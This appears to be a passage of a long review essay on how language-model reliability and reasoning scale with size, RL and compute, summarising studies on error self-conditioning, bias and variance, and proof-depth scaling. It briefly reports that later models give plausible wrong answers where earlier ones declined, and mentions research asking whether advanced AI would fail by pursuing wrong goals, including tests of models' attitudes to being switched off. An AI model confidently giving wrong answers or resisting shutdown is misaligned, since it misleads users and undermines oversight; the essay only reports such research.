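Thinking did remove the effect. Here "thinking" means that a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which developers train it to do with RL. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 however many of the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. RL rewards success at the task, so it may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model works through each turn afresh. Their experiments do not settle which matters more, but some evidence supports the second. Gemma3 12B did better when the team deleted older turns from its context, though this works only because the task never requires anything older than the latest total.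 Gemma3 models still showed the effect when they wrote out their working and all of it stayed in the context.

Asking models to check their earlier work helped much less. Gemma3 improved at first, but the checks filled its context sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

Planted errors may differ from a model's own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. Performance barely improved even on simple tasks, and a model that caught its own error often repeated it immediately. They attribute much of the failure to the difference between artificial errors and those models make themselves. The same difference could make self-conditioning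 look stronger or weaker in Sinha and colleagues' test than it is in ordinary use.

Evidence from more realistic agents is mixed. Sinha and colleagues judged that something like self-conditioning had occurred in about 20% of annotated failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation). They caution that judging which steps in such tasks are correct is subjective. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had recovered from one error also recovered from 56.8% of later errors, including 76.0% of those of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. Some of this may only reflect easier tasks or better agents, which would make recovery more likely both times. But the two results are compatible, because the wrong totals in the running-sum test stay in the record uncorrected, whereas an agent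 that has fixed an error has an example of the fix in its record.

### Size against thinking

In another test, Sinha and colleagues put many words into a single turn and searched for the largest number of words a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, Qwen3 32B and Gemma3 27B could not add up even two words. Neither could DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, or Kimi K2, with about a trillion. Among thinking models, Claude Sonnet 4 managed around 400 words and GPT-5 more than 1,000.

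Extra compute at answering time had much effect only when it went into one continuous line of reasoning. Having Gemma3 12B produce many separate answers and taking the most common one improved its performance only slightly, even with as many tokens as written reasoning would have used.

When models could write out their reasoning, horizons at ten words per turn still rose consistently with model size. The benefits of size and thinking therefore seem to combine on this task, but among models that answered directly, no increase in size lengthened horizons nearly as much as thinking did.

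### Consistent errors and random ones

A model that always picks the same wrong answer has a different problem from one that picks a different answer each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by running the same questions at least 30 times and splitting the error:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. The team, from an Anthropic research programme, calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It wanted to know whether a very capable AI would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, but the split between bias and variance is also relevant to reliability.

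The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 with thinking turned on. The tasks included MMLU, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, software bugs from SWE-bench, and questions about a model's attitude to things like being switched off. The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

To measure the effect of size, the team grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, judged by how long Qwen3 32B had reasoned about them, since accuracy is lower on questions that take longer. Larger Qwen3 models did better in every group and improved fastest on the hardest questions. The share of error due to variance fell with size on easy questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the team describes the rise as noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, while variance shrank much more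 slowly on hard ones. The pattern was similar on GPQA and in Gemma3, but Meta's Llama3 models did not follow it on MMLU.

A rising variance share does not mean that a model has become more erratic. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute divides the bias part of the error by ten but only halves the variance part. With invented starting values, the error changes like this:

| Compute | Bias part | Variance part | Total error | Variance share | Nines gained |
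|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2000 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 50% | |
| 10 | 0.0200 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 83% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.0020 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 96% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 99% | 0.31 |

The total error falls to a sixteenth of its starting value, but variance's share of it doubles, and the gain in nines shrinks towards 0.30, the rate at which variance alone improves. The part of the error that falls more slowly eventually determines how fast the total falls. If the finding about hard questions is right, random error could slow the gains on those questions even while the model's average answer keeps improving. Hägele and colleagues' results cannot supply real numbers for the table, because it treats error as a failure rate and they mostly measured error from the probabilities given to each answer.

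Random errors are also easier to fix. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. They acknowledge that averaging doesn't help with actions that nobody can undo, so it wouldn't help an agent that had already deleted the wrong file.

They also trained models with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters on identical data. Each model was trained to imitate a simple procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Both parts of the error fell as the models got larger, but bias fell faster than variance. This experiment isolates the effect of size far better than comparing released models does, although the models were tiny and the task was very different from language.

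Critics objected to the measure soon after publication. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would count as highly incoherent despite making almost no errors. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that the first model would be much better to have, and that he trusts measured trends over thought experiments about future systems. He was defending a forecast of how advanced AI will fail, but as a measure of reliability, the variance share does have the weakness the critic describes, because it leaves out how often the model fails.

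Another post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments are compatible with conclusions other than the team's. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty. They partly addressed this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much less consistent but similarly accurate.

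### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

The best-known argument that larger models are less reliable came earlier, in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They studied how scale and training to follow instructions affected models in several families. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too, but even the most developed models made some mistakes at the lowest levels of difficulty. Early models often avoided questions they could not answer, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. The later models' answers also changed less when a question was reworded, though not at every level of difficulty.

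"Less reliable" in that title does not mean that the models got fewer answers right. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, described the main concern in Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* as a mismatch between where people expect a model to fail and where it does fail. That mismatch matters a good deal to anyone deciding which answers to check, but it can exist even while the failure rate, which is what nines measure, falls steadily. The comparison also mixes the effects of size and instruction training, and how often a model says it doesn't know may depend more on how developers train it to respond than on its size.

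Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These examples, which they call anecdotal, show that the problems still existed in late 2024. They don't include rates, so readers can't tell from them whether the problems were growing.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, makes a similar claim based on systematic measurements in three model families. He compared each model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model. At the start of a response, the gap was up to seven times smaller for larger models, but their knowledge deteriorated up to 39 times more over the course of the response. After a made-up statement, a model's own uncertainty returned to normal within one token, while the risk of another lasted up to 23 times longer. This is a failure of calibration, the match between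 a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a user could not rely on low uncertainty as a sign that the model had recovered.

Chakrabarti's headline figures do not establish his abstract's opening claim that "Bigger language models are less reliable". A model that starts closer to the stronger one has more room to decline, so it could decline more steeply and still be ahead at the end. He also reports that a variance-like part of the squared error grew from 31% to 49% between 1.7B and 14B, but this is a share of the error and has the same weakness as the share reported in *The Hot Mess of AI*. His result fits Sinha and colleagues' better than his title suggests. In both, a larger model starts from a better position but still tends to follow one error with another.

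### Whether larger models give the same answer twice

Experiments on repeatability have produced conflicting results, partly because they vary different things. In *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models gave more consistent answers when researchers changed the prompt. When only the order of the worked examples changed, every model scored above 0.9 out of 1, with Llama 3.1 70B highest and Llama 3.1 8B lowest. Changing the language of the question made the answers far less consistent.

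*EasyMath* (2025) reports how much models' scores varied over ten runs of a mathematics test. The standard deviation was 1.71 percentage points for a model with 135 million parameters, 1.11 for one with a billion and 0.30 for one with 4 billion. However, the three models came from different families. The largest also got about 91% of the questions right, compared with about 24% for the smallest, so there were fewer questions on which its answers could vary between right and wrong.

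Computer chips can produce slightly different token probabilities from the same input, for example when they process it alongside a different number of other requests. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these differences in four Gemma3 models, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and found them about equally large at every size. The differences come from how the hardware and software do the calculation, so there is little reason to expect better training to remove them.

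*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested whether models identify the same structure in a prompt each time they analyse it. In one of three model families, the larger model's analyses were much less reproducible. The larger Mistral model's were slightly more reproducible, by 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference could easily have been chance. The third family showed no trend. The researchers conclude that greater size can make this kind of reproducibility substantially worse, but reject the claim that it generally does.

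A model that usually succeeds can fail when a request changes slightly. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires success on ten closely related versions of an instruction. On instructions about the number of words, Qwen3 32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%, and GPT-5 from 96.0% to 88.0%. On another type of instruction, Qwen3 32B fell from 69.2% to 12.0%. If its failures in the first test had been independent, Qwen3 32B would have passed all ten versions only 16% of the time, rather than 40.0%. Its failures therefore clustered on particular instructions, which its average accuracy does little to identify.

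### From model size to training compute

If every model in a family learns from the same amount of text, training compute rises in proportion to model size. On that assumption, Qwen3 32B took eight times as much compute as Qwen3 4B, and Gemma3 27B took nearly seven times as much as Gemma3 4B, so each family covers slightly less than a tenfold increase. Sinha and colleagues' finding about size is good evidence that more pretraining compute makes execution more reliable over such a range, but it can't show whether the next tenfold increase would improve reliability as much.

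The assumption may also be wrong. Developers can train larger models on more text, which makes compute rise faster than size. They also often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. The small model then benefits from the larger model's training compute, so comparing the two by size understates the effect of compute. RL and other later training may differ between sizes as well.

Comparing model sizes, even within a perfectly matched family, misses some effects of training compute, because a developer can also use compute to train a model of the same size on more text or with more RL. A larger model also performs more operations for every token it generates, so its advantage may come partly from the extra compute it uses while answering.

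### Whether any result amounts to a nine per tenfold

If every tenfold increase in compute added a nine of per-step reliability, horizons would grow in proportion to compute. The best model in the running-sum test lasted fewer than 15 turns, so its average accuracy per turn was below 95.5%, or less than 1.35 nines. If that model was Qwen3 32B, and Qwen3 4B had an eighth of its compute, the smaller model would last less than two turns at a full nine per tenfold increase and about seven at a third of a nine.

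Sinha and colleagues charted horizons by model size but left fitting a scaling law to further study. A law fitted to turns rather than compute, over a single order of magnitude, would only weakly support any particular exponent. Larger models sustained longer runs even where single steps looked nearly perfect, which supports the direction of Douglas's claim but does not establish the rate.

In the *EasyMath* scores, errors fell from about 76% to 9% as parameters rose thirtyfold, which works out to roughly 0.6 nines for every tenfold increase in size. But the models also differ in their developers, their training data and probably the amount of text per parameter, so this figure could be far from the effect of compute alone.

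Thinking brought much larger gains. If errors are independent, adding more than 1,000 numbers correctly 80% of the time requires an error rate of about 0.02% per number, or more than 3.6 nines. By the same calculation, the models that could not add two numbers without written reasoning had less than one nine. GPT-5 differs from them in many other ways, including training compute, which OpenAI has not published. But DeepSeek R1, which was trained with RL to reason, also did substantially better than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without that training. A developer could therefore gain nines without a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

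Scale may also improve reliability only up to a point. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that every task has a maximum reliability, set by how much of the answer a model can determine from the information it has. If a request is ambiguous, for example, a larger model cannot know which meaning the user intended, but a follow-up question could settle it. Such a limit would not explain the failures on the running-sum task, where the prompt fully determines every answer.

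## Experiments on how reasoning grows with compute

The running-sum test gave models nothing to work out, so it cannot show whether reasoning improves more slowly than execution. Hardly anyone had measured that when Douglas spoke. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review from the following month, found only circumstantial evidence that larger models reason better. Researchers had fitted scaling laws to mathematics word problems, but developers train models especially carefully on mathematics, so those laws could be misleading about reasoning in general. The review called for broader laws and described conclusive proof of a limit as equally valuable.

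Researchers have since varied pretraining compute, RL compute and inference compute (the compute a model uses while it answers). Inference compute is not part of training compute, but much of RL's benefit comes from teaching models to use more of it.

### Facts and code in pretraining

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At a fixed budget, a larger model trains on less text, so each skill has a best model size. The team measured loss on the correct answers in 19 datasets of factual questions and programming tasks. They used code as a stand-in for reasoning, which is hard to define.

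Models recalled facts best with more parameters and less training text than would minimize overall loss, while they did best on code with fewer parameters and more text. Part of the difference came from the training mix, which was 58% knowledge-rich documents and 20% code. When Roberts and colleagues raised the share of code, the best model size for code rose. But at equal shares, facts still needed more parameters than code. They suspect that facts are harder to compress, so a model needs more room to store them.

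When models differ only in size, all the extra compute goes into parameters, which suits recall better than it suits code. If reasoning behaves like code, it could appear to gain little from compute in such a comparison, even though it would have gained more if the compute had been used to train on additional text.

The mix of training data can also matter more than the compute budget. At the smallest budget, adding code lowered the loss on code more than moving to the next budget did. A developer who raised compute and the share of code together would see a steep improvement and could easily credit all of it to compute.

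The study compares best model sizes, so we can't use it to determine whether code improves more slowly than recall with each tenfold increase in compute. Its largest budget was 1/200 of the 6 × 10²³ FLOP that AI21 Labs reported. Code is also an imperfect measure of reasoning, because a model can predict much of a program's text without reasoning.

*Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) examines how large a model must be for reasoning to emerge during pretraining. In a model of the best size for its data, each parameter supports at most about 0.008 bits of information relevant to reasoning, far less than a parameter can memorise. At that rate, a billion parameters support 8 million bits, or one megabyte. Larger models can do as well, but they don't need the extra parameters, and prolonged training may make them overfit, or fit the training examples at the expense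 of new ones.

Under this law, ten times as many parameters support ten times as much reasoning-relevant information, provided the data contain that much. If they don't, making the model larger doesn't help, and reasoning stops improving for lack of data rather than because of diminishing returns to compute. With ten times the compute, a developer who follows Hoffmann's advice to increase model size and text at the same rate can train a model with about 3.2 times as many parameters, which would support 3.2 times as much information. This figure measures capacity and cannot be compared directly with a test score.

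### The price of deeper proofs

RL experiments come closer to measuring reasoning. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated logic problems of controllable difficulty. Each problem gives the model a list of facts and rules with invented words, such as "If Alice is abcde, Alice is bcdef", and four possible conclusions, exactly one of which follows. To make a problem, their program builds a complete proof of each conclusion, then breaks three of the proofs by removing or altering one fact or rule. The wrong conclusions look as plausible as the right one, so the model has to search for a proof. A problem's depth is the number of levels of inference between the given facts and the conclusion.

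The team trained Qwen3 4B, with its thinking mode off, separately for each maximum depth. It rewarded only correct final answers and counted the training steps until the model got 90% of new problems right. In every case the number of steps *T* closely followed a power law in depth *D*:

*T* = *aD*ᵞ

The exponent γ grew as the team added more kinds of rule. A tenfold increase in training multiplies the depth a model can handle by 10 to the power 1/γ, which gives the following figures.

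| Rules allowed | γ in training steps | Depth bought by tenfold steps | γ in FLOP | Depth bought by tenfold FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If–then" only | 1.05 | 9.0 times | 1.44 | 4.9 times |
| Adding "and" | 1.67 | 4.0 times | 2.26 | 2.8 times |
| Adding "not" | 1.77 | 3.7 times | 2.26 | 2.8 times |
| Adding "or" | 2.11 | 3.0 times | 2.62 | 2.4 times |
| Adding "for all" | 2.60 | 2.4 times | 3.12 | 2.1 times |

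Doubling the depth of the problems takes about two to six times as many steps, or about three to nine times as many FLOP. The FLOP figures are higher because deeper problems have longer prompts and answers, so each step takes more compute. Wang and colleagues prefer to count steps for that reason, but a developer's costs depend on the FLOP.

An exponential curve fitted worse than the power law for every set of rules. If the compute required grew exponentially with depth, every tenfold increase in compute would add the same number of levels, so depth would be linear in log compute. Under the power law, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds more levels than the last, so reasoning, measured by depth, grows faster than linearly in log compute. Even with the richest rules, one tenfold increase in FLOP would take a model from depth 3 to about 6, and a second would take it to about 13.

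The differences between rows still give some support to Douglas's contrast. With only "if–then" rules, each extra level of depth means following one more link in a chain, which is close to execution. With richer rules, the model has to combine several premises and rule out alternatives, and the same increase in FLOP adds less than half as much depth. Every row uses the same unit, starting model and RL method, so a change of unit cannot explain the gap. Prompt length cannot explain it either, because the model needed 80 steps to learn problems of depth 96 with only "if–then" rules and prompts of about 3,000 tokens, but 98 steps to learn problems of depth 8 with "for all" included and prompts of 744 tokens.

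However, depth understates how much reasoning the richer problems require. A rule with two premises makes the proof branch, so a proof of a given depth can contain many more inferences. This may account for part of the gap.

If errors are independent and the number of inferences grows in proportion to depth, these results imply that each tenfold increase in FLOP adds roughly 1/γ nines of reliability per inference, or 0.69 with "if–then" rules and 0.32 with the full set. The second figure is probably too low because of the branching. By this estimate, RL comes fairly close to adding a full nine per tenfold increase on the simplest problems.

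### How training changes the exponent

Wang and colleagues got different exponents for the same rules when they changed the training method. With "and" included, γ in training steps was 1.70 when problems of all depths came in random order. It fell to 1.33 when the depth increased gradually as the model improved, and rose to 2.36 when the model saw only the deepest problems. A tenfold increase in steps therefore multiplied the depth by 5.6 with gradual training and by 2.7 with only the deepest problems. The exponent was also higher with an older RL algorithm than with the team's usual one (2.05 against 1.70).

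In RL on these problems, better training changed the exponent of the scaling curve. This is an exception to Ord's argument that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given loss by a constant factor and leave the curve's shape unchanged. When reasoning improves slowly with compute, the cause may therefore be a poor training curriculum rather than diminishing returns inherent in the problem.

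The problems a model trains on also affect how much it improves at other tasks. The team tested its models on eight mathematics, science and general reasoning benchmarks. The original Qwen3 4B averaged 49.4%. Training with the richest rules raised this to 60.1% after 414 steps, and the score was still rising. With the two simplest sets of rules, it levelled off at about 52%. After about 100 steps, the gains ranged from 2.3 points with the simplest rules to 6.3 with the richest.

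The power law held over a limited range. With the richest rules, the greatest training depth was 14. Most of the main curves come from a single run at each depth, and all the models were small. Accuracy was close to guessing at about three times the depth a model had trained on. Deeper training raised that limit roughly in proportion, so extra training kept helping throughout the tested range.

### Scores that approach a ceiling

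RL experiments on ordinary mathematics and programming problems usually measure the share of problems solved, which, unlike depth, cannot keep growing. Laber, Shafi and colleagues note in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) that earlier studies disagree. Some find that pass rates improve ever more slowly or stop improving as compute grows, while others find that loss falls as a power law. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of measure, because a pass rate can level off while loss keeps falling as a power law.

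One of the studies they cite is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025), who found S-shaped curves with a ceiling. Such a curve can take this form:

*P* = *P*₀ + (*A* − *P*₀)/(1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ)

Here *P*₀ is the pass rate before RL, *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets the curve's steepness. Suppose *P*₀ is 20%, *A* is 80%, *C*ₘ is 100 and *B* is 1. As compute rises from 1 to 10,000 in tenfold steps, the pass rate goes from 20.6% to 25.5%, 50%, 74.5% and 79.4%, with gains of about 5, 25, 25 and 5 percentage points. A team could therefore report accelerating returns if it measured only the first two increases, or sublinear growth if it measured only the last two.

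The ceiling of such a curve depends on the model and the training method as well as the test, so it can be well below 100%. It limits reliability, as a floor on the error rate does. A model with a ceiling of 80% can't exceed 0.7 nines unless the developer changes something that raises *A*. A method that only reaches the same ceiling sooner saves money but doesn't make the finished model better. Short runs can hide this difference, because the method that is ahead early on may have the lower ceiling.

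### What OpenAI's charts imply

OpenAI published two charts of o1's scores on AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians. One plotted the scores against RL compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but in October 2025 Ord worked out from the spacing that each axis covered about a hundredfold increase.

By his reading, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would therefore take about 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart, with o3 added, fitted this estimate, as the score rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute. Each tenfold increase in RL compute thus added about 15 points (0.2 nines), compared with about 30 points (0.3 nines) for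 inference compute.

Both relationships are roughly linear in log compute over the range shown, which Ord acknowledges is probably the middle of an S-curve. The charts also show only one company's results on one kind of problem.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining, using two earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, he concluded that matching one GPT generation through RL would take about a million times the RL compute. That figure is much less reliable than his reading of the charts, because it multiplies exponents from different systems and tasks, and a small error in either changes the result greatly. If RL needed only one and a half times as many tenfold increases as inference, the figure would be about 30,000 times.

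Increasing RL nevertheless added little to total training compute at first, because developers had used so little of it. In Ord's illustration, total training compute is 1.01 times pretraining compute for o1 and 1.1 times for o3, so a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. The same gain from RL therefore requires a much larger increase in total compute later on. A plot of reasoning scores against total compute across these years will show a jump followed by a slowdown, even if the effect of RL itself stays linear in log compute.

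### How much a reward can teach

Ord had looked for the cause of RL's inefficiency a month earlier in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative republished. It compares how much information a model gets from pretraining and from RL. In pretraining, each token provides perhaps three bits for most of the run. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, a model may write 10,000 tokens to get at most one bit. On agent tasks that take a million tokens, it gets less than a millionth of a bit per token.

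These are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord cautions that a bit about whether a model's solution worked is far more useful than one about the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Developers can also reward partial success.

One reader pointed out that a low yield does not explain a shallow slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining, its curve would lie further to the right but be equally steep. For the slope to fall, learning must become less efficient as training continues. Ord accepted the point, and the two agreed that this might happen because answers get longer during training. DeepSeek R1's grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of steps, compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the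 slope. Wang and colleagues' exponents in FLOP exceed those in steps for much the same reason.

The reader expected RL to turn out one and a half to two times worse than pretraining, not three times as Ord's figures implied. Developers had little reason to pay for better training problems while RL was cheap, but they will have more as it gets expensive. Wang and colleagues' results with gradual training show that the choice of problems can make a difference of about that size.

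The information argument implies, as Ord mentions only in a footnote, that a model already good at a task learns very little from each further attempt. A pass or fail carries the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. It carries 0.47 bits at 90% success, 0.08 at 99%, and about 0.01 at 99.9%. Steady gains in nines are still possible, though. If cutting the error rate tenfold always takes the same number of failures, each new nine takes ten times as many attempts as the one before. That is exactly one nine per tenfold increase in compute, as long as the attempts don't get longer.

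### Whether RL or longer thinking deserves the credit

RL improves a model's answers at a fixed length and also trains it to make good use of longer chains of thought. Ord attributes most of the initial gain from reasoning models to this second effect, because in the example he examined, RL let the model use chains of thought about 30 times longer. In OpenAI's comparison of o1 and o3, he found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times as much RL. At a fixed length, a tenfold increase in RL compute therefore improved results about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

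The main objection was that inference compute alone could not have produced the gains. xAI's Grok 4 had perhaps 10,000 times as much RL as an earlier version of itself. By Ord's ratio, the earlier version should match the finished model if it thinks for 100 times as long, but nobody in the exchange expected it to. Without the training, a model soon stops benefiting from thinking longer, and RL raises the level at which this happens.

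Ord replied that he largely agreed, and that his point was about who pays. A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for long chains of thought every time the model answers. Both positions fit the evidence, because training and inference compute multiply each other's effects. The improvement therefore can't be split into a share for each, just as a rectangle's area can't be split between its width and its height. Experiments can still measure how much RL helps at a fixed chain-of-thought length, or how much longer chains help a fixed model, but these measurements give different results.

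The first measurement matters more for Douglas's claim, which is about training compute. Wang and colleagues do not separate it from the second. During training, they capped answers at 8,192 tokens but let them grow longer within that limit, and gradual training worked partly because long chains of thought appeared earlier.

Ord suspects that RL also improves a narrower range of abilities than pretraining does. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose as targets, so a gain on one test used to indicate gains on many others. RL mostly improves what developers train for. Training on invented logic problems did raise scores on mathematics and science tests, but those tests also require long chains of inference, so this transfer is not evidence that RL makes a model better at very different tasks.

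### Larger problems for larger models

Laber and colleagues studied what size does for models that already think at length. They tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had made by training smaller models from other developers on the outputs of R1. Each model received more than 4,000 problems of four kinds:

- adding up a list of numbers
- checking whether brackets are properly nested
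- deciding whether a string of digits contains an even or odd number of ones
- finding the item at a given position in a list

The number of items, *n*, ranged from 2 to 500. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as problems got larger:

*p*(*n*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞) exp(−*n*/*ν*)

Here *p*₀ is the chance of success on the smallest problems, *p*∞ is the level it settles at on very large ones, and *ν* measures how large a problem a model can handle. For addition, *ν* rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. *ν* grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so doubling the parameters multiplied *ν* by 1.6.

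Results on the other tasks were weaker. The table gives the exponents from whichever of the team's two statistical models fitted better, with randomness at the recommended setting.

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Problem size bought by tenfold parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.85 | 4.9 times |
| Position in a list | 0.52 | 0.19 to 0.86 | 3.3 times |
| Even or odd | 0.25 | −0.07 to 0.57 | 1.8 times |
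| Brackets | 0.07 | −0.17 to 0.30 | 1.2 times |

On the last two tasks, the other statistical model put the exponent at 0.69. It assumes that all the AI models settle at the same accuracy on very large problems. On the bracket task, though, the larger ones settled near 50%, the accuracy of guessing, while the smaller ones often failed to give any answer and settled near zero. This estimate is much less secure than the addition result, because a fit that leaves out this difference can easily confuse the ability to finish an answer with the ability to handle larger problems.

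Laber and colleagues call this growth sublinear, the word Douglas used, but they mean relative to the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds more than the one before, so their result does not support a claim that reasoning grows sublinearly with orders of magnitude.

These tasks also probably don't measure reasoning in the sense used here, because anyone who knows how to add can add 300 numbers, given patience. The formula for independent errors predicts the exponential decline, and in that formula an exponent of 0.69 means a gain of 0.69 nines for every tenfold increase in parameters. That is close to the rough figure of 0.6 from the *EasyMath* scores, which also mixed models from different developers.

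To work out the return on training compute from the exponent, we need to know how the models were made. If all five had learned from the same amount of text, a tenfold increase in compute would give the full 4.9-fold gain on addition. If the amount of text had grown in proportion to model size, the gain would be only about 2.2-fold. The 70-billion-parameter model also started from Meta's Llama, while the others started from Qwen, and all five benefited from the compute that had gone into R1.

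Larger models did not reach correct answers in noticeably fewer tokens. For an answer of the same length, the 70-billion-parameter model used nearly 50 times as much inference compute as the smallest one.

Laber and colleagues offer a possible reason for the slow growth. Large problems may require several abilities at once, such as writing longer chains of thought than any in the training data, and performance may depend on whichever ability improves most slowly.

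### The results by unit

The experiments report very different-looking curves, and most of the difference comes from what each team put on the vertical axis.

| Evidence | Compute or size varied | Unit of reasoning | Form | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charts, as Ord reads them | RL compute | AIME score | Linear in log compute | About 15 points |
| OpenAI's charts, as Ord reads them | Inference compute | AIME score | Linear in log compute | About 30 points |
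| Wang and colleagues | RL compute in FLOP | Proof depth at 90% accuracy | Power law | 2.1 to 4.9 times the depth |
| Laber and colleagues | Parameters | Size of problem | Power law, sublinear per parameter | 1.2 to 4.9 times the size |
| Khatri and colleagues | RL compute | Pass rate | Saturating | Large in the middle, small near the ceiling |
| *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* | Parameters | Bits of information | Linear per parameter until the data run out | Up to ten times the information |

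Gains per tenfold increase in compute shrink only on the curves that saturate, and only in their upper half. Where the problems can keep getting larger or deeper, no such slowdown has appeared within the tested range. However, Douglas was talking mainly about pretraining, where the evidence is thinnest. Roberts and colleagues had models at nine pretraining budgets but used them to find the best model size for each skill, not to compare how fast the skills improve.

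## Benchmark scores against training compute across released models

Controlled pretraining experiments have mostly used far less compute than Douglas was talking about. Commercial models do use that much, so researchers plot their benchmark scores against estimates of their training compute and fit a line. With compute on a logarithmic axis, the slope gives the gain in score per tenfold increase in compute. But released models also differ in developer, data, training methods and release date, and the slope reflects these differences too unless researchers control for them.

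### The gain per tenfold

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) fits such lines to scores on GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA's science questions, and MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a set of competition problems. Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, and some did worse because they misunderstood the question format. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5 they rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter. Many of the best models, including o1, are missing because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

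The two slopes are easier to compare as odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. After correction for guessing, a rise from 38% to 50% on GPQA multiplies the odds by 2.4. A 17-point rise centred on 50% on MATH multiplies the odds by 2.0.

The models behind the GPQA line differ in much more than compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about twenty times as much compute as DeepSeek-V2, yet the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% and DeepSeek-V2, released almost a year later, scored 42%. The estimate for GPT-4 could also be off by a factor of two or more. Comparing models within a family avoids some of these problems. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly five times as much compute as the 70B version and scored 51% against 45%, a gain of about 9 points per tenfold increase. But each score has a margin of about three points, so the true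 slope could be close to zero or close to 20.

The largest regression of this kind comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson at MIT. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and relates the log-odds of each model's MMLU-Pro score, corrected for guessing, to the logarithm of its training compute. It also controls for developer and release period, which removes much of the effect of better methods. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.2, a gain of 0.34 in base-10 log-odds.

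The gain was smaller among models trained with more compute. The team split 122 models from major developers at their median compute. A tenfold increase tripled the odds in the lower half and multiplied them by 1.6 in the upper half (0.48 and 0.20 in log-odds). The difference is more than twice its standard error if the two estimates are independent. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the 100% cap on scores cannot explain the difference, which is the best evidence from released models that each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

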